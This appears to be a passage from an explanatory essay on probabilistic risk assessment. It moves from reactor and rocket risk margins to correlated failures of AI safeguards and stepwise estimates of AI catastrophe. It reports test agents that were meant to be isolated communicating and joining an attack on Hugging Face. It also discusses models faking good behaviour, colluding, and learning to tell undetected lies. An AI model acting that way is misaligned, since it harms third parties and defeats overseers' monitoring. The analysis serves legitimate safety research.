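| 0 | At least 125 flights of the same or an equivalent system, with the risk no longer falling | All four launch systems after 125 flights |
| About 1 | New system with little time pressure, safety ahead of cost and schedule, open management and familiar technology | Delta's first 75 flights |
| About 2 | Moderate time pressure, cost and schedule at least as important as safety, and a tendency to top-down management | Atlas's first 75 flights |
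| About 2 | Significant time pressure and new technology, but safety first and open management | The Shuttle's first 75 flights, if NASA had put safety first |
| About 4 | Significant time pressure, new technology, cost or schedule at least as important as safety, and a tendency to top-down management | The Shuttle's first 75 flights, with some support from reactors |
| Up to 9 | Extreme time pressure, safety far behind cost or schedule, very top-down management, and technology well beyond past experience | First 75 flights of Soyuz and Molniya |

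If NASA wanted a total risk of at most one in 500 and the right margin was 4, the modelled risk would have to be no more than one in 2,500.

Benjamin and colleagues multiply the known risk rather than add a fixed amount to it, because fixing a known danger often reduces unknown ones too. After the Columbia accident, for example, NASA photographed each Shuttle in orbit to look for damage from foam, and the same pictures could reveal damage from meteoroids. Benjamin and colleagues concede that this reasoning doesn't hold if engineers fix only the exact fault that caused an accident.

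### How far to trust the margins

The table has nearly as many conditions as cases, so its four launch systems can't show whether Soyuz did worse than Delta because of time pressure, management or technology. One row describes a Shuttle programme that never existed. In Delta's row, the recommended margin is about 1, although Delta's unknown risk is near zero in the paper's own comparison.

"Known risk" also means something different for each type of system. For the Shuttle, it comes from a risk model with some of the hindsight removed. For reactors, it is a prediction made in 1975, and for the other rockets, it is the part of the failure rate that lasted. Soviet engineers may well have expected many of their early launches to fail, so the ratio of 10 doesn't show that anyone's risk assessment was ten times too low.

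The upper figure for reactors comes from a count that stops just after an accident, and such counts tend to overestimate the accident rate. The standard correction is to leave out that last accident. This gives one accident in 4,000 reactor-years, which is five times WASH-1400's estimate instead of ten.

Other equipment gives broadly similar results. Benjamin and colleagues cite data in which new hydromechanical devices failed up to 12 times as often as mature ones, and new Army systems up to six times as often. They assume that better technology explains a factor of two in each case, which leaves ratios of about 6 and 3. That assumption is based partly on the Shuttle, so these results aren't fully independent support.

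A bigger limitation is that multiplying can't correct an estimate that is far too low. Ten times NASA management's figure for the Shuttle is only one in 10,000 per flight, but NASA lost two Shuttles in 135 flights. TEPCO's estimate for Fukushima was about one in a million per year, and ten times that is still only a hundredth of the risk from a tsunami that melts a core once in 1,000 years. The margins are suitable only for a thorough model that covers all the main hazards.

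The formula from Ord and colleagues works better when a hazard is missing, because its term for an unsound model doesn't shrink when the model's risk estimate does. Someone who had allowed a 10% chance that TEPCO's assessment omitted a once-in-1,000-years disaster would have put the risk at about one in 10,000 a year. But that person would have had to supply both the 10% and the 1,000-year figure.

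### First flights

Models usually describe a machine after engineers have fixed its early faults, so they tend to understate the risk of the first few flights. Cross and Vesely (2018), in *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data*, start from launch records instead. They looked at the first two flights of new or heavily modified American rockets since 1980, leaving out developers with fewer than five successful launches. Fifteen of the 151 flights failed, about one in 10, with a 90% range from one in 16 to one in 7.

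A rocket with more engines has more parts that can fail, so Cross and Vesely also calculated failure rates for individual parts. On these early flights, each first-stage engine failed about 1% of the time and each upper-stage engine about 2%. For a hypothetical rocket with three first-stage engines, two solid boosters and two upper-stage engines, they calculated a total failure probability of 13.4%, or about one in 7.5.

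The estimate falls to 7% after one successful flight, 2.4% after five and 1.3% after ten. The first success nearly halves it, which makes sense only if new rockets differ a lot, with some almost free of faults and others likely to fail immediately. Analysts also give some credit for parts that have already flown on other rockets, which in one example lowers the first-flight estimate from 13.4% to 9%.

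To combine the launch record with a risk model, Cross and Vesely use a weighted average:

p = (1 − f) × (model's estimate) + f × (early-flight estimate)

The weight *f* is 1 for a completely unproven design and 0 for a mature one. If the modeled risk is one in 500, the risk based on the early-flight record is one in 10, and *f* is 0.5, the combined risk is about one in 20. This calculation has the same form as the soundness formula, but its fallback number comes from real launches. Engineers still choose *f* by judgment, and Cross and Vesely warn that new technology may fail in ways that no earlier rocket has.

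NASA officials declined to give a figure for the risk before Artemis II, which took four astronauts around the Moon in 2026 on the second flight of a new rocket. John Honeycutt, who chaired the mission management team, said new rockets had historically succeeded only half the time, Scientific American reported. That is much worse than Cross and Vesely's one failure in 10, perhaps because they counted only experienced developers and included modified versions of older rockets. Honeycutt suggested that the risk of the mission not going to plan was between one in 50 and one in two, according to the public radio station KWBU (2026), but said there was too little data for a proper number.

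After one success, Cross and Vesely's hypothetical rocket has an estimated failure risk of about one in 14, which falls within that range but covers only the launch. The crew returned safely (NASA, 2026), but that is little evidence of which figure was right, since the chance of success would have been 93% if the risk was one in 14 and 98% if it was one in 50.

### Models that are already too high

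These corrections nearly always raise an estimate, which is a mistake if the model already overstates the risk. Regulators choose pessimistic values because they want a plant to be safe even if conditions are worse than expected. Rasmussen's team did the same, although its job was to produce a realistic estimate. As in the Apollo calculation, caution in many values can add up to a large overstatement.

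Lewis and colleagues point out that fires don't fit the two-way forks of an event tree, because they can be large or small, and people may put them out early or late. Treating every fire as severe overstates the risk, but ignoring small fires may miss some that spread. People also disagree about how much operators can improvise, which explains much of the hundredfold gap between estimates for the Browns Ferry fire.

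The soundness formula does little to correct a model that overestimates risk. If there is a 10% chance that the model is unsound, the formula can lower an estimate by at most 10%, but it can raise one a thousandfold. Analysts who know that a model overestimates risk need to correct the model itself.

Analysts who remove cautious assumptions from a model should also use a larger factor to correct for what it leaves out. Suppose WASH-1400's cautious assumptions doubled its estimate for the accidents it covered, and the final figure was still four times too low. The true total was then eight times a realistic estimate for those accidents. An analyst who removed the caution but still multiplied by four would get half the true total.

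### Ranking risks

One result from WASH-1400 shows why the Lewis group trusted the study's rankings more than its absolute probabilities. Rasmussen's team found that the largest contributor to the risk of a core melt in the pressurised water reactor was a problem with check valves, which keep water from flowing backwards. By 1978, the problem had been dealt with at the reactors that had it. The valves were worth fixing whether a core melt would happen once in 20,000 reactor-years or once in 5,000.

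Rankings of accident sequences are more reliable than absolute risk estimates because some errors cancel out. If every sequence is five times as likely as modeled, the order stays the same. But a ranking can't include a sequence that the model leaves out. TEPCO's engineers could have worked through their whole list of internal events without considering the sea wall. Uneven caution can also distort the order, for example by putting fires above pump failures only because the fire model is more pessimistic. A ranking also can't show whether the total risk is acceptable, which a government wants to know when deciding whether to allow a reactor.

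### John Downer's criticism

Some critics think nobody can calculate the total risk at all. Downer (2017) argues in *The Aviation Paradox* that tests and models can't establish the extremely low failure rates that reactors and airliners need. American regulators require critical aircraft systems to run for a billion hours between failures on average, and testing one system for that long would take about 114,000 years. Engineers therefore test the parts for much shorter times and multiply their failure probabilities, assuming that backups fail independently. The tests are also only approximations. For instance, engineers fire dead birds into jet engines but disagree about which birds to use, how many, and how fast.

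Airliners nevertheless turn out to be about as reliable as the calculations predict. Downer attributes this to manufacturers changing their designs very little, airlines flying huge numbers of similar aircraft, and investigators learning from each crash. The real evidence for a new airliner's safety is the record of earlier ones. Concorde, which broke with earlier designs, had one fatal crash in about 50,000 flights, which Downer puts at roughly ten times the rate of conventional airliners. One crash is weak evidence, but Delta's good early record also fits his explanation.

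Reactors lack these advantages because only about 400 are running and their designs vary widely. Downer concludes that experts can't objectively know the probability of a meltdown and that it is probably higher than they estimate. In *Disowning Fukushima*, Downer (2013) argues that the method remains in use despite accidents because experts dismiss each one as irrelevant to other plants. He also recounts that Brookhaven National Laboratory, the preferred contractor for WASH-1400, refused to predict accident probabilities from so little data and called the idea "charlatanism".

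The world's 20,000 reactor-years of operation give a rough average accident rate for its reactors, and were enough to show that some official figures were far too low. Downer is right that no operating record could confirm a figure of one in a million for a particular plant. He also claims that WASH-1400 ended official study of a major accident's effects, but Lewis and colleagues credit the report with the first systematic calculations of delayed cancers and contaminated land.

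He suggests that governments could study the consequences of a large meltdown, plan evacuations for one, and reconsider building several reactors on the same site. These steps don't depend on a better probability estimate.

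## Shared failures among safeguards on AI systems

AI developers use redundancy too. A company might train a model to refuse dangerous requests, have a second model check what the first one does, and ask a person to approve anything risky. Harm then requires all three safeguards to fail together, just as core damage requires all three cooling trains to fail. This approach is called defence in depth. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, note that Google DeepMind and OpenAI both appeal to it when describing their safety work.

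### What three safeguards are worth

Suppose each of three safeguards misses one dangerous action in ten. If their misses are independent, one dangerous action in 1,000 gets past all three. If instead one dangerous action in 20 is of a kind that none of them can detect, and each safeguard still misses one in ten overall, about one in 20 gets past all three, which is 50 times as many.

A milder weakness also greatly raises the chance that all three safeguards fail together. Suppose a tenth of dangerous actions are hard to spot, and each safeguard misses half of those and one in 18 of the rest, which keeps its overall miss rate at one in ten. About one dangerous action in 79 then gets past all three. Although the safeguards share no parts and don't influence each other, they fail together because some cases are harder than others, as happened with Knight and Leveson's student programs.

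Shared weaknesses may matter more for AI than for reactors. A person misusing a model can search for a gap in its safeguards, and so might a capable model with goals of its own, whereas a pump's faults aren't chosen to disable its backups too. If every safeguard misses the same one kind of action in 20, and the person or model can find it, the chance of failure is much higher than one in 20.

### Do different models make the same mistakes?

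Language models often make the same mistakes, so using models from different companies to check each other may not avoid shared weaknesses. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions on Helm, a public leaderboard run by Stanford. When two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average across pairs, compared with 33% for random picks. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, the figures were 42% and 13%.

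Models from the same company shared more errors on both leaderboards. On the second, which published more details, models with the same underlying architecture or a similar size also shared more errors. More accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong. In the regression for Helm, two models of average accuracy from different companies agree on about 60% of the questions they both get wrong. If both are one standard deviation more accurate, they agree on about 74%.

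Some similarities between models are hard to see from outside. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. Buying both would have given a customer almost no diversity.

Random picking is a low standard, because multiple-choice questions often include a tempting wrong answer that people would choose too. The 60% also covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it doesn't measure how often both are wrong, which a safety calculation requires.

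A hiring simulation in the same paper comes closer to that. Twenty firms each interviewed the quarter of applicants they ranked highest. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, 0.3% would have got no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Not all of those rejections were mistakes, since some applicants suit no firm.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, corrected for accuracy more directly. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will be both right or both wrong on 82% of questions even if their errors are independent. The simplest version of the correction is

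similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two models agreed in this sense on 91% of questions, they would score 0.5. Independent models would score 0. The full measure also treats two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probability each model gives to each answer.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with models from other developers in the same band. The mistakes of more accurate models were more alike. Harder questions produced only slightly more similarity, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain much of the trend.

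Two better models may still be safer together than two weaker ones, even if they share a larger fraction of their misses. If two checkers each miss 20% of dangerous actions and share half of their misses, 10% of dangerous actions get past both. If they improve until each misses 5% and they share four-fifths of those misses, only 4% get past both, but someone who assumed the misses were independent would have expected 0.25%.

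Similarity between models also affects how they grade each other. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge answers from 39 others, and the judges favoured models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after adjusting for accuracy. One judge marked as correct 71% of the answers from a smaller model from its own family and 67% of those from a competing model. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the smaller model had scored 41% and the competing model 51%.

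### How much a different kind of check helps

Agents are AI systems that act for a user, for example by running commands or changing files. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often checks on an agent's actions fail together. The checks were a list of 174 fixed rules and four language models acting as judges. The test used 1,119 example actions, of which 560 should have been blocked.

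| Pair of checks | Missed by each alone | Missed by both, if independent | Missed by both, as measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two AI judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Rules and an AI judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

Yang converts such results into a number of equivalent independent layers:

n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g)

Here g is the geometric mean of the checks' separate miss rates. Pairs of judges were worth about 1.2 to 1.6 layers, and the rules with one judge were worth 1.8 to 2.1. Choosing judges from different companies made little difference.

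These results support the common argument that diverse safeguards help even when their failures are not fully independent. Adding a second AI judge halved the misses, while adding the rules cut them about eightfold, even though the rules alone performed slightly worse than the judge alone. Under a stricter count, all four judges together missed 19 of the 560 actions, and adding the rules reduced that to two.

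A check's accuracy alone poorly predicted how much it added to other checks. When Yang tested an expanded set of rules, the rule layer's own miss rate fell by a fifth. But every group of three judges had already caught all the actions that the extra rules caught, so adding those rules did not help the groups catch more.

The eightfold gain is probably optimistic. People had adjusted the rules using two of the test's three collections of actions. On the third, the rules missed 53% of the actions they should have stopped, so they would catch only about half of the other check's misses even if the two checks failed independently. The measured 1.3% also comes from only seven actions, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 2.6%. Nobody in the test adapted their actions to get past the checks.

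Yang's results also depend on whether a human reviewer is available. One judge referred 47 of the 560 actions to a person. Its miss rate was 1.4% if those count as caught and 9.8% if they don't. A company with no reviewer, or with one who approves nearly everything, should use the 9.8% figure.

Redundancy brings a similar partial gain in software written by AI. According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), Nogueira and colleagues gave 224 programming problems to twelve models. Taking the majority answer of five programs improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if the programs' errors had been independent.

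Differences between models can also help in training. Goel and colleagues had weaker models label the training data for stronger ones, which raised the stronger models' average accuracy from 75.1% to 82.5%. The gains were larger on tasks where the two models had made less similar mistakes. This is a correlation, and they couldn't vary similarity alone to test whether it caused the larger gains.

### Which alignment techniques could fail together?

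Developers also use several alignment techniques, which are ways of making an AI system behave as intended. Dung and Mai tried to work out from the literature which of these would fail in the same circumstances. They considered seven conditions:

- developers are unwilling to pay the cost of safety, such as a less capable model
- AI abilities become extreme or jump suddenly
- models learn early in training to fake good behaviour
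- AI systems collude with each other
- training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general
- checking a piece of work is not much easier than doing it
- good behaviour learned in training doesn't carry over to new situations

They then judged which conditions could defeat each of seven techniques.

| Technique | How it works | Conditions that could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
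| Human feedback | People rate a model's answers, and training favours the ones they prefer | 5 |
| AI feedback | Another model does the rating, following written principles | 6 |
| Weak-to-strong training | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | 6 |
| Debate | Two models argue opposite sides and a person picks the winner | 5, and 1 unclear |
| Representation engineering | Developers alter internal patterns linked to traits such as dishonesty | 2 |
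| Scientist AI | Developers build a system that explains and predicts but doesn't pursue goals | 1, and 2 unclear |
| Iterated amplification | People split hard tasks into easier ones for AI helpers, then train a new model on the results | 2 |

Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training are cheap and fit the way companies already train models, but they have nearly the same weaknesses. AI feedback and weak-to-strong training have the same six, and human feedback has all of those except collusion. A company that combined all three might therefore gain much less than one would expect from three techniques.

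Dung and Mai are more hopeful about combining debate with representation engineering. Debate might expose a model that is faking good behaviour, and representation engineering avoids most of debate's weaknesses. According to their table, the only weakness the two methods clearly share is that good behaviour might not carry over to new situations. Nobody knows yet whether the methods would work well together in a leading model.

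This is a conceptual study, and Dung and Mai call it exploratory and uncertain. They deliberately chose general conditions that might affect many techniques, so some of the overlap comes from that choice. They also left out monitoring and safety testing, which might fail in different circumstances from training. Their treatment of iterated amplification is inconsistent, because they mark it in the table as having no problems with faking or collusion but warn in the text that it may be prone to both.

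The counts can't go straight into a risk calculation either. Two techniques that can both fail under one likely condition could be a worse combination than two that can both fail under five very unlikely ones. Someone would still have to estimate how probable each condition is and how often each technique fails under it.

### Agents that were supposed to be isolated

Sometimes an analyst has a good reason to assume independence, but the barrier that justified the assumption fails. In July 2026, OpenAI ran cybersecurity tests on many agents that were supposed to have no contact with each other. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 of them communicated anyway, and that about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. These counts are approximate because METR, which evaluates AI systems,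 had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that it described as often unreliable.

METR also found that the agents reached some results together that they couldn't have reached alone. A risk assessment of one agent at a time would have missed this, much as TEPCO's assessments missed what could happen when several reactors had emergencies at once.

Communication between AI agents can make a safeguard failure more widespread even if it doesn't make the first failure more likely. Suppose each of 1,200 agents has a one in 1,000 chance of finding a way around some safeguard. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 70%, whether or not they can communicate. Probably only one or two get around the safeguard if they are isolated, but all 1,200 might if they can share what they find.

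### Adapting probabilistic risk assessment to AI

Nobody can divide a neural network into parts with their own failure rates, as engineers do with a reactor's pumps and valves, and its behaviour can change whenever its developers retrain it. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) compares assessing an AI system's risks to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running.

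Their version of PRA replaces precise failure rates with broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, for the likelihood and severity of each harm. Assessors choose a band using test results, reference scales and judgment, and write down their reasons. This avoids false precision, but the uncertainty grows quickly when they combine several bands. If three safeguards each fail somewhere between one time in 100 and one time in ten, and their failures are independent, all three fail together between one time in a million and one time in 1,000. If they might share all their failures, the upper end rises to one in ten.

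Another substitute for a failure rate is the "key risk indicator", which *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) defines as a measurement used as indirect evidence of risk. For example, experts might use a model's score on a hacking test to estimate how much the model would improve an attacker's chance of success at each step of a real attack. The score measures only what the model can do under test conditions, so the estimate depends heavily on the experts' judgment.

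Wisakanto and colleagues have assessors look for dependence by considering a system's features in pairs, such as a skill and the access that would let the system use it. Larger combinations are too numerous to go through one by one, so assessors consider only those that somebody has already seen or thought of. They can also use a Bayesian network, a diagram that gives each event a probability for every combination of the events that influence it. This applies the chain rule properly, but an event with ten yes-or-no causes needs 1,024 probabilities.

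Most models of AI risk assume that their parameters are independent. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, calls this assumption "rarely justified". A model with ten parameters has 45 pairs that might be related. For example, an AI system that is good at one step of an attack is probably good at the others.

Suppose an attack has three steps, and analysts think a new AI system is equally likely to have a 90% success rate at all three or a 10% success rate at all three. The average for each step is 50%. As with the two valves from one company, multiplying the averages underestimates the risk, giving a 12.5% chance of completing the attack instead of 36.5%.

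Wisakanto and colleagues look for overlooked hazards with a structured list of a system's capabilities, knowledge and access, and the parts of society it could affect. For each item, assessors ask what harm would become possible if it rose to its highest plausible level while everything else stayed the same. They also trace paths forwards from the system and backwards from possible harms, as in event trees and fault trees. The search includes harm from a system doing a task well, which an analyst looking only for malfunctions would miss.

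Wisakanto and colleagues accept that nobody can list every hazard, so they tell assessors to add their own. This is sensible, but the experiment with car faults suggests that people who start from a ready-made list will add too few.

Current risk models cover only some scenarios, so many of them may in effect give lower bounds on risk, according to Jackson and colleagues. The results are lower bounds only if the figures for the included scenarios aren't too high, and there is little evidence to check that. No AI catastrophe of the kind the models cover has happened, and records of near misses are poor. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes AI risk modelling as nascent compared with risk modelling in other safety-critical industries.

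One proposal from the workshop is to build several models on different assumptions and see whether their results agree. Agreement would be reassuring only if the models didn't share data or omissions. Some researchers also use language models to make estimates in place of human experts, who are scarce and expensive. Jackson and colleagues warn that this is partly circular, since the language model may have the same kind of design as the system being assessed. If it also has the same blind spots, it could overlook the same dangers.

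## What the engineering record implies for stepwise estimates of AI catastrophe

Stepwise estimates of AI catastrophe multiply the probabilities of each step given that the earlier ones have happened. Reactor studies use the same chain rule, so stepwise estimates might share the faults that made some engineering estimates too low.

### Carlsmith's six steps

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), by Joseph Carlsmith, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gives a well-known stepwise estimate of the chance that AI systems seeking power in ways nobody intended would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. An existential catastrophe is an event that drastically reduces how good humanity's future could be. Carlsmith's argument concerns AI agents that make and carry out plans, understand what they could achieve by gaining power over people, and outperform the best humans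 at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or hacking.

In 2023, the forecasting company Good Judgment asked superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting world events, to estimate the probabilities of the same six steps. *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2023) gives their median answers.

| Step, assuming the earlier ones have happened | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
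|---|---|---|
| Building such agents becomes possible and affordable by 2070 | 65% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| Agents that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than agents that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 58% |
| Some agents in use seek power in unintended ways and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5% |
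| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| All six steps, multiplied | 5.1% | 0.2% |

Carlsmith rounded his result to 5% and told readers to treat the numbers as very tentative. Using low values at every step gave him about 0.1%, and using high values gave about 40%. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. In May 2022 he raised the overall figure to more than 10%, without giving new figures for the individual steps.

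Other readers put their own numbers into the same argument. Rohin Shah, in the Alignment Newsletter, got 3% and then decided about 4% was better. Nate Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, thought 5% was much too low.

The superforecasters gave the first three steps a combined probability of 42%, twice Carlsmith's 21%. They gave the last three 0.5%, a fiftieth of his 25%. Some of the disagreement about the last three is moral rather than predictive, because the sixth step is largely a moral judgment about a world that AI systems control. If the superforecasters had given that step Carlsmith's 95%, their probability for all six steps would be 0.5%.

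### The first two steps since 2021

AI agents now plan and carry out long pieces of work by themselves, and on some research tasks they have surpassed the best human experts. Companies compete hard to build better ones. These agents may still not understand power well enough to meet the full definition. Some other kind of AI may also turn out to be more useful, which was the main reason Carlsmith gave the second step 80% and not more. (Some critics have misread the 80% as the chance that anyone would try to build AI agents.) Even so, 65% and 80% would be hard to defend today.

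If both steps are now certain, Carlsmith's other four figures multiply to 9.9%. That is close to his revised estimate, although he made that revision in 2022 and may have had other reasons for it.

The later figures should probably change, however. Carlsmith gave the third step only 40% partly because researchers might have 50 years to learn how to control AI systems' objectives. Agents that meet most of his definition arrived in about five years. But he also expected early misbehaviour by weaker systems to warn people, and some of that has happened, as when OpenAI's test agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. He doubted that such warnings would be enough, since people can recognise a problem without solving it, and a system trained not to lie may learn to tell only lies that nobody detects. The damage from the July attack was far below $1 trillion, so it doesn't settle the fourth step.

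### Yudkowsky's charge

Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that stepwise estimates tend to be too low, and calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. His main example is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver from August 2015. Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination, gave him a 50% chance at each, and arrived at about 2%. By the time Trump had passed four stages, Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, while prediction markets implied 74%.

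Yudkowsky blames three faults:

- People multiply probabilities that don't assume success at the earlier stages, or they try to assume it but don't change their minds enough.
- They treat every stage as necessary when there are ways around some of them.
- They prefer middling probabilities, so anyone can make an event look unlikely by listing more stages.

All three have counterparts in reactor studies: shared causes of failure, missing floods, and poor figures for single components.

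Silver's forecast is weaker evidence than it looks. Events with a 2% chance happen one time in 50, and Yudkowsky chose this example because it had gone wrong. Bettors in the markets had also seen how Trump won the early contests and who was left to oppose him, which Silver couldn't have known in August. Even so, a candidate who has passed four difficult stages is probably stronger than he seemed at the start, and assigning 50% to every stage doesn't account for that.

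### Steps that share a cause

Suppose a catastrophe requires five steps. Each step has a 90% chance of happening if the world is dangerous, with AI systems that are hard to control and companies that take risks, and a 20% chance if the world is safe. A forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that the world is dangerous.

The average probability of a single step is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41. There are two ways to go on from there:

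- Multiply the averages: 0.41<sup>5</sup> = 0.012, or 1.2%.
- Work out each world separately and then average: 0.3 × 0.9<sup>5</sup> + 0.7 × 0.2<sup>5</sup> = 0.177, or 17.7%.

The second answer is right, and it's 15 times the first. Almost all of that probability comes from the dangerous world. The steps are like two valves from a company of unknown quality. If the forecaster knew which world this was, one step happening wouldn't make another more likely. Since the forecaster doesn't know, each step that happens is evidence that the world is dangerous, which makes the remaining steps more likely.

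The chain rule also gives 17.7% if the forecaster supplies properly conditional figures, which are 41%, 66%, 83%, 88% and 90%. After two steps, the probability of the dangerous world has risen from 30% to 90%. People may find it hard to revise their views that far in response to events they are only imagining. If the forecaster moves each later figure only halfway from 41% to its correct value, the product is 5.7%, about a third of the right answer. A forecaster can therefore believe the figures are conditional and still get a result that is much too low.

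Carlsmith meant all his figures to be conditional, and he warned that he might not have adjusted them enough. He seems to have tried, since he writes that the chance of very damaging failures "goes up a lot" once one assumes the second and third steps. His figures don't climb steadily like the ones in the example, but they don't need to, because his steps are about quite different things, so we can't tell from the numbers alone whether he conditioned well.

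The same dispute arose over a newer estimate. A philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares, and put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI at 2.6%. Max Harms, who is also at MIRI, wrote a long reply. As Harms restates them, the five steps are:

- people build AI that could take over (90%)
- ordinary training doesn't make it safe (30%)
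- better alignment methods don't either (30%)
- people fail to notice the danger and shut the AI down in time (40%)
- the AI is able to defeat humanity (80%)

Bentham's Bulldog answered Yudkowsky's charge by saying that each figure already assumed the earlier protections had failed. Harms responds that saying so doesn't make it true. He objects in particular to the blogger's use of "the outside view on each step", meaning a general caution about uncertain claims. Harms thinks a forecaster who has already imagined several specific failures can't rely on general caution for the next one.

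Harms has a good point about the second and third steps. If ordinary training fails because nobody understands what an AI system has learned, the better methods could easily fail for the same reason. Raising the third figure from 30% to 60% doubles the estimate to 5.2%, and raising the fourth to 60% as well brings it to 7.8%. Bentham's Bulldog could reply that researchers who had seen ordinary training fail would work much harder on the alternatives. They would then be disagreeing about how AI research will go, and the number of steps in the estimate can't settle that.

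### Do the reviewers' figures move together?

About a dozen people reviewed Carlsmith's report for Open Philanthropy, and most gave their own figures for the steps. *Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023) found that the reviewers' figures were positively correlated for most pairs of steps. For example, reviewers who thought safe agents would be much harder to build also tended to think that power-seeking would end with humanity losing control. The post suggests that a general outlook, such as expecting sudden jumps in AI abilities, can influence several answers at once.

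This is very weak evidence. There were few reviewers, and the analysis left one out and filled in missing figures for another. The correlations also overlap because each step appears in several pairs, so an ordinary significance test doesn't apply. The post itself says readers should put almost no trust in the result.

Even a strong correlation wouldn't show that any reviewer had made a mistake. One reviewer may be more pessimistic than another about every step, even if both have conditioned perfectly. But the correlation matters when combining their estimates. Suppose one reviewer gives 90% at each of six steps and another gives 30%. Their overall estimates are 53% and 0.07%, which average to 27%. Averaging their figures at each step instead gives 60%, and multiplying across the six steps then gives only 4.7%.

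### The most that dependence could add

In the example with three cooling trains, assuming independence could make an estimate thousands of times too low. The same assumption can't make Carlsmith's estimate wrong by that much.

Suppose he had ignored his own rule and estimated the probability of each step without assuming the earlier ones. However closely the steps were linked, the chance of all six happening could not exceed that of the least likely one, which is 40%, or about eight times his estimate. For three trains that each fail one time in 100, the same reasoning allows the chance that all three fail to rise from one in a million to one in 100, a factor of 10,000.

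Backup pumps rarely fail, so multiplying a few of their failure rates gives a tiny number, and the probability of a shared cause disabling them all can easily be higher. Carlsmith's steps all have probabilities of 40% or more, so their product never gets that small. Bentham's Bulldog has two steps at 30%, so the corresponding limit is 30%, nearly 12 times the estimate. Those steps are also more like backups, since each is the failure of something people hope will work.

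If Carlsmith's figures are conditional, they already allow for dependence and need no correction for it. They may still be badly judged. The later figures could all be close to 100%, in which case their product with the first would approach, but not exceed, that first figure of 65%. Raising a properly conditional 40% "because the steps are correlated" would count the correlation twice.

Dependence between steps can also lower the overall probability, as it did with the ace and the king. Carlsmith describes how a frightening failure might lead to product recalls, new laws or international agreements. In that case, a trillion dollars of damage would make governments more careful, and humanity might be less likely to lose control than if the same systems had failed quietly. Mechanical parts such as pumps don't respond to each other's failures in this way. If Carlsmith's six figures were unconditional,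 the chance of all six steps could be as high as 40% or, with strong enough negative dependence, in principle as low as zero.

### Routes that skip a step

A catastrophe doesn't have to follow the steps Carlsmith lists, so he calls the product of their probabilities a lower bound. In his examples, someone might build power-seeking agents out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. A company might release one by accident, even though it didn't look attractive to use. Systems that lack one of his three properties might seek power anyway. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases.

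The second and third steps are the easiest for a catastrophe to skip. Few routes avoid the fourth, because a power-seeking AI that permanently took control of the world would almost certainly do a trillion dollars of damage along the way. Carlsmith's figures give a 44% chance that advanced agents become possible but either the second or the third step doesn't happen. If one in 20 of those cases ended in the same kind of catastrophe anyway, that would add 2.2 percentage points, for a total of about 7.3%. If one in five did, the total would be about 14%. By adding only a point or two, Carlsmith therefore treats the unlisted routes as quite unlikely. He may be right, but he gives little argument for it.

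Omissions cause proportionally smaller errors in stepwise estimates of AI catastrophe than in the reactor studies. Including the missing tsunami could raise TEPCO's estimate for Fukushima a thousandfold, but a 5% risk can rise at most twentyfold, to 100%. For the same reason, allowing for the chance that the argument is unsound changes the AI estimate proportionally less.

A bigger danger is that readers will mistake an estimate for one kind of catastrophe for the total risk from AI. Carlsmith left out catastrophes that people cause with obedient AI systems, and ones that faulty AI causes without seeking power. Bentham's Bulldog also treated misuse separately and, according to Harms, gave it a probability of 8%, about three times the 2.6% for misaligned AI. Anyone who quotes the 2.6% as the chance of an AI catastrophe therefore leaves out most of the risk that Bentham's Bulldog estimated.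 People made a similar mistake when they quoted a reactor study that covered only internal events as if it gave the total risk.

Harms lists further routes to catastrophe. A single power-seeking system might cause a disaster even if nearly all the others were safe, provided attack is easier than defence. People might also lose influence gradually as they hand over more decisions to keep up with competitors. And there may be dangers nobody has thought of, which people working from a tidy list tend to underrate.

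### Small errors in every step

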